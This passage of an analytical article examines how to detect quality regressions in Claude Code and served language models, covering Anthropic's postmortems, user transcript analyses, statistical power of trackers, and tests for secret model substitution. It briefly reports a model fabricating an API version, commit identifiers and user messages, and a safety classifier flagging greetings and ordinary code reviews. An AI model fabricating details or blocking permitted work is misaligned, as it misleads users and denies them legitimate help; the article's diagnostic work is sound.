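Cherny replied to the report in early April. He said that hiding the thinking affected only the display and that the model thought as much as before. He attributed the drop in thinking by late February to adaptive thinking and the lower default effort, and recommended a higher effort setting to anyone who wanted more thinking. The lower default can't explain the February drop, because the default didn't change until March. It also could have affected Vanik's sessions only if Vanik was using the default.

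Vanik, writing as noxa in the same discussion, said he wasn't. He had maximum effort on, adaptive thinking off and a high limit on thinking tokens. He believed Anthropic was quietly limiting subscribers to about a tenth of the earlier thinking depth, although the figure in his own report is about a quarter.

If his settings were in place throughout, they rule out both of Cherny's explanations. But he didn't say when he chose them, and people tend to change such settings after they notice a problem. He may well have been on the defaults in February, when most of the drop happened. The release notes show that Anthropic removed the "max" effort level on March 10. It was available again by the time of the discussion, but he can't have selected it in the usual way for all of March unless he kept an older client. The same release fixed a bug that could reset an effort level given at startup. The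 transcripts didn't record effort, so they can't show which level was in effect.

About five hours after his first reply, Cherny posted a different finding about another user, JamesSwift, who had supplied five transcripts. Cherny confirmed from telemetry that these sessions had high effort set on every request. Yet the model had done no reasoning on the turns where it made up an API version for the payment service Stripe, part of a commit identifier and a list of software packages. On turns with deep reasoning, it was correct. Cherny concluded that adaptive thinking sometimes allocated too little reasoning and suggested turning it off while Anthropic investigated.

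This explanation is more specific than anything in the first reply, and in it Cherny concedes that a user with the right settings could still have the problem. The evidence is thin, though, because it doesn't include the total number of turns without reasoning. Adaptive thinking is supposed to skip reasoning on easy turns, so many of those turns were presumably fine. If 300 of 500 turns had no reasoning, three fabrications unrelated to reasoning would all fall on such turns 22% of the time. Cherny could have ruled out this coincidence by counting correct and fabricated answers separately for turns with and without reasoning.

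Users disagreed about whether turning off adaptive thinking helped. One said it made a huge difference, but JamesSwift tried it and soon posted more sessions with similar faults. As *Thinking Depth Regression* points out, Anthropic's postmortem doesn't list adaptive thinking as a cause. Anthropic may have ruled it out, or may have considered it normal model behaviour and not a product fault.

### What the postmortem explains

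The postmortem attributes the complaints to the lower default effort, the caching bug and the brevity instruction. Each affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. Anthropic says that the API (the interface other programs use to access the models) was unaffected and that the company never intentionally degrades its models.

Anthropic had trouble reproducing the problems because an internal experiment with message queues interfered and a change in how Claude Code displayed thinking suppressed the caching bug in most terminal sessions. The brevity instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic doesn't say how many evaluations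 it ran or how much their scores normally vary, so the 3% doesn't measure how much worse the product was for users.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* says that the symptoms in Vanik's data "align closely" with these causes. The dates align much less well:

- The brevity instruction explains nothing in the data, because the transcripts end on April 1, two weeks before it.
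- The caching bug could have affected only the last seven days, and only sessions with an idle hour. It might have contributed to the high rates of interrupts and self-corrections in that period. If Vanik worked in the terminal, the display change may have protected most of his sessions.
- The lower default effort could explain part of the decline from March 4, but only if Vanik was using the default. The ratio of reads to edits fell to half between the week of February 2 and that of February 23, then halved again by the end of March. The first half predates the change.

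The postmortem confirms that Claude Code got worse for many users in March and April, but it doesn't explain most of what Vanik measured. The February decline could have come from Opus 4.6, adaptive thinking, his growing workload or a combination of these.

Some users' experience doesn't fit the postmortem either. In the discussion of Vanik's report, one user of Pi said that Claude models had become unusable over the past month although almost nothing in Pi had changed. Another saw the same habits in Opus 4.6 through GitHub Copilot. If the fault lay only in Anthropic's own products, it shouldn't have affected these users. This is weak evidence, because neither gave counts and both were replying to a popular post about the decline. But a series of logs from a third-party client would make a very good control. A drop in performance in Claude Code alone would support Anthropic's account, and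 a drop in both clients would contradict it.

Press coverage added figures that are hard to date. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the security firm TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, but doesn't give the period or the number of tasks. It also cites tests by the security company Veracode as a sign of the decline, but the versions barely differed in those tests. Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5.

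### Whether the rate recovers

When a company reverses a change, its users get a switch-back test without switching anything themselves. If the lower default effort raised the failure rate, the rate should fall by about as much when the default goes back up. This drop would appear in the interrupted time series as a second step, in the opposite direction from the first.

The two reversal dates that arknill found would strengthen this test. Team users should have improved on April 7 and Max subscribers two weeks later. If both groups improved on the same day, something other than the default effort was probably responsible.

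The caching bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so its effect can be tested within each user's logs by comparing those sessions with the others. Suppose that 4% of turns fail in both kinds of session before March 26, and that during the bug the rate rises to 10% after a long pause and to 5% in the other sessions. The *difference in differences* is (10 − 4) − (5 − 4) = 5 percentage points. The one-point rise in the other sessions is the effect of everything else that changed, assuming those changes affected both kinds equally. The five-point gap should disappear after April 10.

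The brevity instruction lasted only four days and arrived at the same time as Opus 4.7. The April 16 release also fixed a fault that had made the model reread files it had just edited, so the ratio of reads to edits could have fallen that day without the model being any less careful. The number of words between tool calls would be a better measure. It would also help test a Reddit user's claim, reported by InfoQ, that the instruction was still in the system prompt after Anthropic had announced its removal. If it was, the text between tool calls should have stayed short after April 20.

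All of these tests need transcripts that continue past April 20, ideally from users who stayed on Opus 4.6, and Vanik's stop too early. arknill lists five issues from April 22 to 24 as signs of continuing trouble, including another case of invented user messages, but five reports aren't enough to calculate a failure rate before or after the fixes. arknill also recommends staying on version 2.1.109 with Opus 4.6. By arknill's dates, this version came before the higher default effort returned for Pro and Max subscribers, so they would have to raise the effort themselves.

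### A setting that changed within days

Issue #46829 on Claude Code's tracker has logs with a much clearer break. Sean Swanson, who filed it, wanted to know how long the servers kept cached conversations. Transcripts record the tokens written to the one-hour and five-minute caches separately, so he didn't have to infer this from the agent's behaviour. According to yurukusa, Swanson's 119,866 API calls came from two machines and ran from January 11 to April 11.

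*Thinking Depth Regression* reports that every cached token went into the one-hour cache from February 1 to March 5. Tokens in the five-minute cache reappeared on March 6 and 7, and from March 8 they made up 83% to 93% of the tokens written to the cache. *I Scanned 95 Days of My Claude Code Logs* (recca0120, 2026) found the same switch on March 6 in another user's files.

How precisely a changepoint can be dated depends on the size of the step compared with the noise. If a rate goes from p₀ to p₁ and p is the average of the two, the uncertainty in the date, counted in observations, is of the order of

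p(1 − p)/(p₁ − p₀)²

and a 95% range is several times wider. For a cache setting that goes from 0% to 90%, this comes to less than one call. For a failure that goes from 1% to 2% of sessions, it comes to about 150 sessions, or 15 days for someone who runs ten a day. Clustering makes it longer. A doubled failure rate could easily matter more to the user than the cache setting, but no single user's logs are likely to date it to a particular release.

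A precise date can still rule out a cause. *Thinking Depth Regression* first treated the shorter cache lifetime as deliberate cost tuning, in line with a comment by Jarred Sumner of Anthropic, who called it ongoing optimisation work. After the postmortem, it attributed the change to the caching bug instead. But that bug arrived on March 26, so it can't have caused a switch that appears in two users' logs on March 6. The postmortem doesn't discuss cache lifetimes, and Sumner's explanation still stands.

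The switch to a shorter cache lifetime fits Vanik's boundary of March 8 as closely as the hiding of thinking does. It makes resumed sessions more expensive, but it doesn't by itself change what the model reads, so it probably didn't cause the careless edits. Several abrupt changes happened within days of each other in early March, and a gradual decline would appear to match any of them.

recca0120 found a second switch on April 9, when subagents went over to the five-minute cache completely. In a later post, recca0120 (2026) reported that this had lasted 17 days without exception, which takes the logs past April 20, though only for cache lifetimes. The second switch came one day before Anthropic fixed the caching bug. The fix should have reduced cache misses, while the switch would have increased them for subagents. A user who ran many subagents might therefore have seen no drop in token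 use after April 10 and wrongly concluded that the bug was still there.

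## Quality faults under an unchanged model name in August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 17, 2025) describes three server bugs that intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025. Anthropic attributes users' complaints to these bugs alone and says it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Neither the model name nor the client version indicates when the bugs began. The faults of spring 2026, by contrast, were in Claude Code, and transcripts record which version of it was running.

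### Three bugs in the servers

| Bug | Dates (2025) | Models | Published share of requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests routed to the wrong servers | From Aug 5; fix on Sept 4, fully rolled out by Sept 18 | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour (Aug 31) |
| Corrupted output | Aug 25 to 28 (Opus 4.1 and Opus 4), Aug 25 to Sept 2 (Sonnet 4) | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | None |
| Faulty selection of tokens | From Aug 25 or 26 (the postmortem gives both) to Sept 4 (Haiku 3.5) and Sept 12 (Opus 3) | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | None |

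From August 5, some ordinary requests to Sonnet 4 went by mistake to servers that Anthropic was preparing for a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of one million tokens. These requests got worse answers, though the postmortem doesn't explain why. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent many more short requests to those servers. About 30% of the Claude Code users who made requests during this period had at least one message misrouted, but that figure doesn't measure how many of each user's messages were affected. On Amazon Bedrock, the misrouted share of requests peaked at 0.18%, and on Google's Vertex it stayed below 0.0004%.

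The corrupted output came from a misconfiguration of servers running on TPUs, Google's AI chips. A speed optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code might contain an obvious syntax error.

The third bug, in the sampling code that picks each next token, has the longest history. Some probability calculations ran at 16-bit precision and others at 32-bit, so different steps could rank different tokens as most probable, and the most probable token was sometimes dropped from the candidates. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025 it rewrote the code to remove the cause and took the workaround out. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in the fast, approximate method that finds the most probable tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations,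 this method returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the fault appeared or disappeared depending on whether debugging tools were on.

Anthropic had already announced one fault in Opus 4.1 separately, in a notice quoted in Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*. According to the notice, the fault lasted from 17:30 UTC on August 25 to 02:00 UTC on August 28. Anthropic blamed a rollout of its inference stack, the software that runs the models, and later found the same issue in Opus 4. Users might have seen "lower intelligence, malformed responses or issues with tool calling in Claude Code". The dates and models match the corrupted-output bug, so this is probably the same fault, although Anthropic doesn't connect the two in either announcement.

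The notice gives the times to the half hour, so a user who still has the old transcripts can compare turns inside those 56.5 hours with turns just before and after. A weekly failure rate would hide much of the fault, because 56.5 hours is only about a third of a week.

### Why the bugs took weeks to find

Users began to complain in early August, and Anthropic opened an investigation late in the month. The first complaints looked like normal variation in feedback. Once the bugs overlapped, the reports contradicted one another because each bug produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. Complaints jumped on August 29, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them to the load-balancing change, which seemed routine.

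Anthropic's evaluations also missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a bad token breaks a command, an agent can read the error message and try again. The task still succeeds, so an evaluation that scores only the final result shows no change, but the user sees more errors and waits longer. Counting incidents in transcripts would be more sensitive to this kind of fault.

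Anthropic had far more transcripts than any user, but its privacy controls limit when engineers can read them, especially if the user hasn't submitted them as feedback. The engineers therefore couldn't easily examine the sessions they needed to reproduce the bugs. Users could read their own sessions, but each saw only a small part of the traffic.

### How a partial fault disappears in an average

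Suppose that a share f of sessions runs into a fault, that healthy sessions fail at rate p₀ and that affected sessions fail at rate p₁. The observed failure rate is

p = (1 − f)p₀ + f × p₁

Subtracting p₀ gives p − p₀ = f(p₁ − p₀), so the visible rise is the true rise multiplied by f. The number of sessions needed on each side of the boundary to detect it is about

n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p(1 − p)]/(p − p₀)²

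The 7.85 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 80% *power*, the chance of detecting a real difference. Because the rise is squared in the denominator, halving f roughly quadruples n. The next table uses p₀ = 2% and p₁ = 20%, so the fault makes an affected session ten times as likely to fail.

| Share of sessions affected | Observed failure rate | Sessions needed on each side |
| --- | --- | --- |
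| 1% | 2.18% | 99,000 |
| 5% | 2.9% | 4,600 |
| 16% | 4.9% | 620 |
| 30% | 7.4% | 240 |
| 100% | 20% | 44 |

No individual user has 99,000 sessions before and after an update. A vendor does, but it must first identify the failures, and most automatic classifiers have errors larger than a rise of 0.18 percentage points.

Anthropic's 0.8% and 16% are shares of requests, and an agent session contains many requests. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted independently, a session of 100 requests would have a 55% chance of containing at least one misrouted request. If the misrouted requests came in long runs, far fewer sessions would be affected, but each would be affected much more severely. The published shares therefore don't determine f for sessions.

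A fault with a distinctive symptom is much easier to detect. Thai characters almost never appear in an English-language coding session, so p₀ is close to zero and a single case is informative. If 1% of sessions are affected and 20% of those contain stray characters, about 1,500 sessions give a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. That is still a lot for one user, but a small fraction of 99,000. An analyst who suspects a serving fault should therefore count ordinary failures and also search for output that a healthy server would almost never produce.

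### Users who stay on a faulty server

Misrouted requests tended to come in runs. Anthropic describes its routing as "sticky", so once the wrong server had answered a request, the same server was likely to answer the follow-ups. It is unclear whether this ended with the conversation or carried over to the user's next session.

Suppose a user's server assignment carried over from one session to the next. In an invented example, 1,000 users run 100 sessions each, and the router keeps ten of them on a faulty server throughout. At the failure rates in the table, those ten users have about 20 failures each and the other 990 have about two. Any of the ten would find very strong evidence of a regression in their own logs. They would be right about their own sessions but wrong to conclude that the model had gotten worse for everybody. An unaffected colleague would also be wrong to call the complaint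 imaginary.

The overall failure rate is again 2.18%, but it is even harder to distinguish from 2% because the failures cluster by user. The design effect in the later period is about 2.5, which raises the number of sessions needed on each side from 99,000 to about 176,000.

Counting the badly affected users works much better than averaging. At a failure rate of 2%, only about one user in 29,000 would have ten or more failures in 100 sessions, so 1,000 unaffected users would probably include none. Nearly all of the ten users on the faulty server would have that many. Real users differ in how often their agents fail, so a fair test would compare each user's failure rate with their own earlier rate. The test also needs logs from many users, which only the vendor or a shared collection can supply.

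### A different model under the selected name

In the 2025 cases, the right model ran on a faulty server. A different model can also answer while the user's setting stays the same. After Fable 5's release on June 9, 2026, a safety classifier checked requests to it, and Claude Code reran any flagged request on the default Opus model, which was Opus 4.8 on Anthropic's own interface.

*Claude Opus 4.8がnerfされた可能性の検証v2* lists seven GitHub issues about this from the three days before Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. Users reported that the classifier had flagged a bare greeting and ordinary code reviews. In issue #67009, a user reported that the session didn't return to Fable afterwards. Claude Code can also switch to a fallback model when the selected one is overloaded or unavailable.

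The field to check is `message.model`, which holds the model name Claude Code stores with each response, because the setting shows only what the user asked for. Claude Code resends the flagged request to Opus, so the new response should carry the Opus name. Checking this field wouldn't have revealed any of the three bugs of 2025.

Sorting turns by the selected model creates the same dilution as a partial fault. If Fable failed on 1% of turns and Opus 4.8 on 3%, and Opus answered a quarter of the turns in "Fable" sessions, Fable would appear to fail 1.5% of the time. Sorting by `message.model` corrects the labels, but the two groups still aren't comparable, because the classifier sent Opus 4.8 more of the requests that looked risky, such as security questions, and often did so in the middle of a conversation that another model had started. These differences alone could raise Opus 4.8's failure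 rate.

### Comparing samples of a model's output

A user's transcripts are poorly suited to testing whether the served model has changed, because no two sessions contain the same requests. Outsiders instead send fixed prompts many times and compare the answers statistically. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a formal test. The tester collects answers to the same 20 to 25 prompts from the service and from a reference, which can be a trusted copy of the model or the same service at an earlier date. The similarity k of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The distance between the two samples is

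average k within the reference + average k within the service − 2 × average k between the two

If both samples come from the same model under the same conditions, the three averages differ only by chance, so the distance is close to zero. To get a p-value, the tester shuffles the answers between the two samples many times and counts how often the resulting distance is at least as large as the original.

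With ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against watermarked models and *quantised* ones, which store their weights at lower precision to save money. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's service for one model) from nine companies that served Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. The test flagged 11 of them as different from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

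A single check is cheap, but constant monitoring is expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of hourly tests at $146 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $0.14 for its own method. That method sends the single letter "x", asks for one token and records the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary a little between requests, so the test compares their averages over two periods.

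To measure sensitivity, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five small models, some with only one step of extra training. They scored each method by the probability that an altered model looks more different than an unaltered one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Log probabilities scored 0.915 and model equality testing scored 0.670. The researchers also followed 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with publicly available weights. They could not confirm most of the suspected changes. Two providers declined to give details, and one of them, Nebius, said it made changes regularly.

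Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities. The ones the paper names are from xAI, OpenAI and makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Log probabilities also describe the candidate tokens before the server picks one, so they might not show a fault like Anthropic's third bug.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the text of the answer. It looks for prompts on which two candidates for the first token are almost exactly tied. At *temperature* zero, the setting with the least randomness, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on these prompts it alternates. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing. With five such prompts and three answers to each, the method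 scored 0.9. Hourly tests would cost $2.20 a year, again at GPT-4.1 prices. Model equality testing scored 0.61 at the same cost.

In 23 days of daily checks on 53 endpoints, this method found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirms one of them. On January 29, the provider Together AI redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

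### Tests for partial substitution

A provider that secretly sends some requests to a cheaper model creates the same mixture as a partial fault, and several papers start from the dilution formula. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends each prompt once to the service and many times to a local copy of the model. It scores every answer by how expected its words are, then ranks the service's answer among the local ones. If the models are the same, all ranks are equally likely. The test works with ordinary prompts, so a dishonest provider can't easily recognise it and answer with the real model.

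Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask the service for random numbers and strings, because each model has its own habits when it tries to be random. When a substitute answered 30% of requests, their test caught it 85% of the time, with false alarms in 1.7% of honest cases. These figures cover only pairs of models whose habits differ enough. The test also estimates the affected share by solving the dilution formula for f:

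f = (p − p₀)/(p₁ − p₀)

Here p is the share of answers that look untypical of the claimed model. If p₁ is unknown, setting it to 1 gives a lower bound. The same method works for failure rates. If a partial fault raises the rate from 2% to 7.4%, it must have affected at least 5.5% of sessions.

Substitution is harder to detect when it affects a smaller share of requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, scores each answer by how unlikely it is under the claimed model and counts the extreme cases. It first adjusts for differences that affect all answers, such as temperature, because these vary among honest providers. When a substitute answered 10% of 200 requests, the test had a power of at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings, for less than $0.16 in API charges. At 5%, the median power was about 0.55. In one setting, where the substitute was an earlier release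 of the same model, the test detected nothing at 10% and almost nothing at 25%. When a different provider served that release, the test detected it 69% of the time at 10%. Under the same calibration, adapted versions of the Gao and Zhu tests never detected a 10% substitution in the main comparisons, though these results come from a preprint presenting a competing test.

Detecting a complete substitution is much easier. *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge and compares the answers with those from the official service. It detected all 155 substitutions tested across 16 endpoints, with no false alarms in 16 controls.

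### Whether these tests would have caught the 2025 bugs

Most of these tests wouldn't have caught the faults, or would have caught them only by luck. The tests by Zhu and colleagues and *API-TAIL* need the model's weights, which Anthropic doesn't publish. *KBF* and the random-number test use a trusted service as the reference, normally the developer's own, which was the one at fault here. The remaining option is to compare the service with its own past, which requires a sample from before August 5.

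For most of August, the routing bug also affected too few requests to be detected reliably. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, a batch of 200 would have contained no misrouted request 20% of the time, so even a perfect detector would have missed the bug that often. The 15 requests in one round of the near-tied prompts would have included a misrouted one about 11% of the time. The daily checks on the 53 endpoints reported a change only when the answers differed by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The true difference can't exceed the share of requests that go to a different model, so it would have been at most 0.16 even in the worst hour.

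The two token-level bugs might have been easier to catch, but Anthropic hasn't published how many requests they affected. Stray Thai characters can be spotted without a statistical test, and Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

A change detected by one of these tests doesn't show that the agent got worse. Gao and colleagues found that the distance between services explained about 39% of the variation in the gap between their scores on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. A provider can change the chips or the precision and alter many words without breaking more code. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues also note that their test can't distinguish an infrastructure change from a new model. If a user's failure rate rises on the same date as a detected change, the server is a plausible cause. If a test that covers every request finds no change,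 that would point towards the client instead. This should have been the case in April 2026, when Anthropic said the API was unaffected.

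## Rerunning a fixed set of tasks before and after an update

Rerunning a fixed set of coding tasks measures the quality of the agent's code, which tests of an API don't do because they compare only the model's words. It also avoids the month-to-month changes in the work recorded in transcripts. The agent gets the same tasks and starting files before and after an update, and the same automated tests check its work. Any difference in the pass rate then comes from the agent, its servers or chance, rather than from harder work or a more watchful user.

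The comparison also requires a score from the old version, and few people run the tasks before something has gone wrong. A tracker that runs them every day already has that score when the update arrives.

### MarginLab's January 2026 alert

MarginLab runs such a tracker for Claude Code. The agent works on 50 tasks a day from SWE-Bench Pro, and the tracker also combines the results by week and month, according to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*. SWE-Bench Pro, from the company Scale AI, has 731 public tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* gives Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem as the reason for the project and quotes MarginLab as saying it is not affiliated with the model developers.

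In January 2026 the tracker reported that Claude Code had passed 54% of 655 runs over 30 days, a statistically significant decline from the 58% baseline. A member of the Claude Code team replied on Hacker News that Anthropic had introduced a harness fault on January 26 and rolled it back on January 28.

The reply confirms that something was wrong that week, but the fault lasted only two days. If the 655 runs were spread evenly over the 30 days, Claude failing every task on both days would have lowered the monthly pass rate by only 3.9 points (58 × 2/30). The fault can't have been that bad, so by itself it can't explain a four-point fall.

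At 50 runs a day, 655 runs would take only about 13 days, so they may not have been spread evenly. In that case, two faulty days would supply 100 of the runs, and the pass rate on those days would have to be about 32% to pull the average down to 54%. That is just about possible, but a fall of 26 points should be obvious in the daily results. If the fault was milder, most of the decline came from something else, possibly chance.

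### How small a decline the tracker can detect

The tracker treats each run as an independent trial that passes with probability p. If the baseline is known exactly, the pass rate in n runs has to differ from it by at least

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

to be significant at the 5% level. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives the tracker's thresholds as about 13.8 points for 50 runs, 4.8 for 350 and 2.3 for 1,400. With a pass rate of 56%, the formula gives the same figure for 50 runs but slightly higher ones for the larger samples.

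The baseline is itself an estimate from a limited number of runs. If it rests on m runs, the threshold becomes

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) × (1/n + 1/m))

When m equals n, this is 1.41 times the threshold for an exact baseline. A true decline equal to the threshold would reach significance only about half the time. The last column of the table shows the decline needed for an 80% chance of detection.

| Runs | Tracker's threshold | Formula, exact baseline | Formula, baseline from as many runs | Decline detected 80% of the time, same baseline |
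| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 13.8 | 13.8 | 19.5 | 28 |
| 350 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 7.4 | 10.5 |
| 655 | – | 3.8 | 5.4 | 7.7 |
| 1,400 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 5.3 |

The January alert is significant only in the third column, where the four-point fall exceeds the 3.8-point threshold, with a p-value of about 0.04. If the baseline also came from 655 runs, the threshold would be 5.4 points and the p-value about 0.14. The fall would still be too small if rounding had hidden part of it, because rates that round to 58% and 54% differ by at most five points. For a four-point fall to be significant, the baseline would need about 5,500 runs, or 110 days at 50 a day.

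Testing every day also creates false alarms. At the 5% level, about 18 days a year would look significant even if nothing were wrong, and half of those would look like declines. *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, by Brown, plots daily results as candlesticks, a chart type from share trading that shows the change from yesterday to today. If each day had 50 tasks, an unchanged agent's pass rate would move by about eight percentage points on an average day, so these charts can easily make noise look like a real change. Tracking two agents, as Brown does, is more useful, because a fall in both on the same day would suggest a problem with the tasks or the test machine.

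### What a better tracker would cost

A co-author of SWE-bench, the benchmark that inspired SWE-Bench Pro, criticised the tracker for running 50 tasks once a day. He would run 300 tasks five or ten times a day, because scores also vary for incidental reasons such as overloaded servers. With those 1,500 to 3,000 daily runs and an exact baseline, the daily threshold would fall to between 1.8 and 2.5 points.

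MarginLab's makers agree that the daily intervals are too wide to be very useful, and they would like larger samples. They estimate that running the 50 daily tasks through the API would cost $100 to $150 a day, so they use a $200-a-month subscription instead. At the same API cost per task, the co-author's design would cost $3,000 to $9,000 a day.

Other commenters objected that a tracker should measure declines caused by busy servers, since users experience them too. They have a point, but with only one batch a day, you can't tell whether performance was poor all day or just for an hour. Spreading the same 50 runs over 24 hours would make the average more representative at no extra cost.

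### Comparing results task by task

An analyst can detect a smaller change for the same money by comparing each task's result before the update with its result after. Suppose an old version passes 174 of 300 tasks (58%) and a new one passes 162 (54%). Treated as two separate samples, these results have a p-value of about 0.32. But most tasks probably had the same result both times, and only those that changed provide evidence about the update's effect. *McNemar's test* compares the number of tasks that went from pass to fail with the number that went from fail to pass. If the update made no difference, a changed task is equally likely to have changed in either direction.

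- If 20 tasks got worse and 8 got better, the p-value is about 0.04.
- If 60 got worse and 48 got better, the p-value is about 0.29.

The totals are the same in both cases. The important number is how many tasks change result at random. A task that passes half the time will give different results in half of all pairs of runs, even when the model version is the same.

Repeated runs of the same tasks allow a similar correction. If task i passes with probability pᵢ, the variance in the simple formula splits into two parts:

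p(1 − p) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ

The second part comes from differences in difficulty between tasks. It cancels out when both versions run the same tasks equally often, so only the first part should count as noise. In an invented set of 50 tasks, 22 pass 95% of the time, 14 pass half the time and 14 pass 5% of the time. The overall pass rate is 57%, and the first part is 43% of the total variance. With 655 runs on each side, counting only the first part lowers the threshold from 5.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

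MarginLab's January alert would pass that test. The tracker apparently used the same small subset of tasks every day, so the simple formula may have been too strict. The results for individual tasks could show whether the fall was more than chance. But runs from the same day share a client version and server conditions, and if these vary much from day to day, the threshold goes up again.

### Swapping the model and the harness separately

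Even a definite decline in MarginLab's results wouldn't show what caused it. Feedbagel quotes MarginLab's policy of always using the latest Claude Code release and the best current model. The tracker runs the ordinary command-line client with no extra software around it, so it measures what a user with automatic updates gets. But the client changes almost daily, so a fall in the pass rate could come from the client, the servers or, on the day of a model release, the model.

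Separating the model from the harness takes four sets of runs on the same tasks, one for each combination of old and new. These pass rates are invented:

| | Old harness | New harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old model | 58% | 57% |
| New model | 60% | 50% |

A user who updates both sees a fall from 58% to 50%. The new model is slightly better than the old one in the old harness, and the new harness costs the old model only one point. Adding these two effects predicts 59% for the new combination, nine points more than it achieves. That gap is the *interaction*:

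interaction = r₁₁ − r₁₀ − r₀₁ + r₀₀

Here r₁₁ is the rate with both parts new, r₁₀ with only the model new, r₀₁ with only the harness new and r₀₀ with both old. If the interaction is close to zero, the two parts have separate effects and the analyst can say how much each contributed. In the table, neither part accounts for the loss alone. Going back to either the old model or the old harness would recover most of the loss, so a user who tried only one of them would wrongly conclude that it alone was at fault. The rejected edits that Ronacher saw with Opus 4.8 in Pi are a real example.

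For rare failures, the interaction depends on the scale. Suppose failures occur in 1% of sessions with the old model and harness, 2% with only the new model, 3% with only the new harness and 6% with both. On the additive scale above, the combination is two percentage points worse than expected. On a ratio scale, there is no interaction, because the new model doubles the failure rate and the new harness triples it, which together give the observed 6%. An analyst should choose the scale before looking at the results.

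Measuring an interaction also takes many runs, because the uncertainty of all four rates goes into the result. With 300 runs in each cell, an interaction has to exceed about 11 points to be significant, so the nine-point interaction in the table would not be. Detecting an interaction of that size 80% of the time would take about 950 runs per cell, or 3,800 in total. At MarginLab's cost per task, those runs would cost roughly $7,600 to $11,400, though comparing results task by task would reduce the cost.

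*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent, on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, holding the model constant so that only the harness changed. The share of tasks solved did not improve significantly, while later releases used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls. Changes to context management and to the layer that communicates with the model were most often associated with lower quality. Every concrete decline the paper describes came from a change that had passed the project's automated checks.

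This is good evidence that a harness can get worse with no change in the model. It is weaker evidence about any single release, because 50 tasks per release are too few to reliably detect a drop of even 15 points. The increase in tokens was much easier to detect. Ben Sghaier and colleagues also found that releases with more new features tended to solve more tasks (a correlation of 0.44). They examined many such patterns in only 35 releases, so this one may not hold for other releases.

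Qwen Code works with models that run on the researchers' own machines, so they could keep everything else fixed. With Claude Code, some of the four cells may not exist:

- Opus 4.8 doesn't run in clients older than version 2.1.154.
- Anthropic can withdraw a model, as it did with Fable 5 in June 2026, and the whole row goes with it.
- An old client that fetches Anthropic's current feature flags may not behave as it once did.

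If only the cell for the new model in the old harness is missing, the other three still give the effect of changing the harness with the old model and the effect of changing the model in the new harness. These add up to the total change, but you can't tell how much of it comes from the interaction between model and harness. In the invented table, this calculation would attribute one point of the fall to the harness and seven to the model, although the new model does better than the old one in the old harness.

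The vendor can fill in cells that users can't, and can test parts of the harness separately, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time. Users can save a full set of results while the old version is still available, but a later comparison would also reflect any server changes made since.

### The same tasks and the same scoring

Comparing two published scores is reliable only to the extent that the task sets match. In April 2026, the score of Opus 4.6 on another benchmark, BridgeBench, fell from 83.3% to 68.3%. That would be a very large decline under an unchanged model name if both runs used the same tasks, but the two percentages don't establish that they did. If each task has one pass-or-fail result, a score of 83.3% is possible with only six tasks, while 68.3% requires at least 41. The smallest set that can produce both scores has 60 tasks,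 with 50 passes in the first run and 41 in the second.

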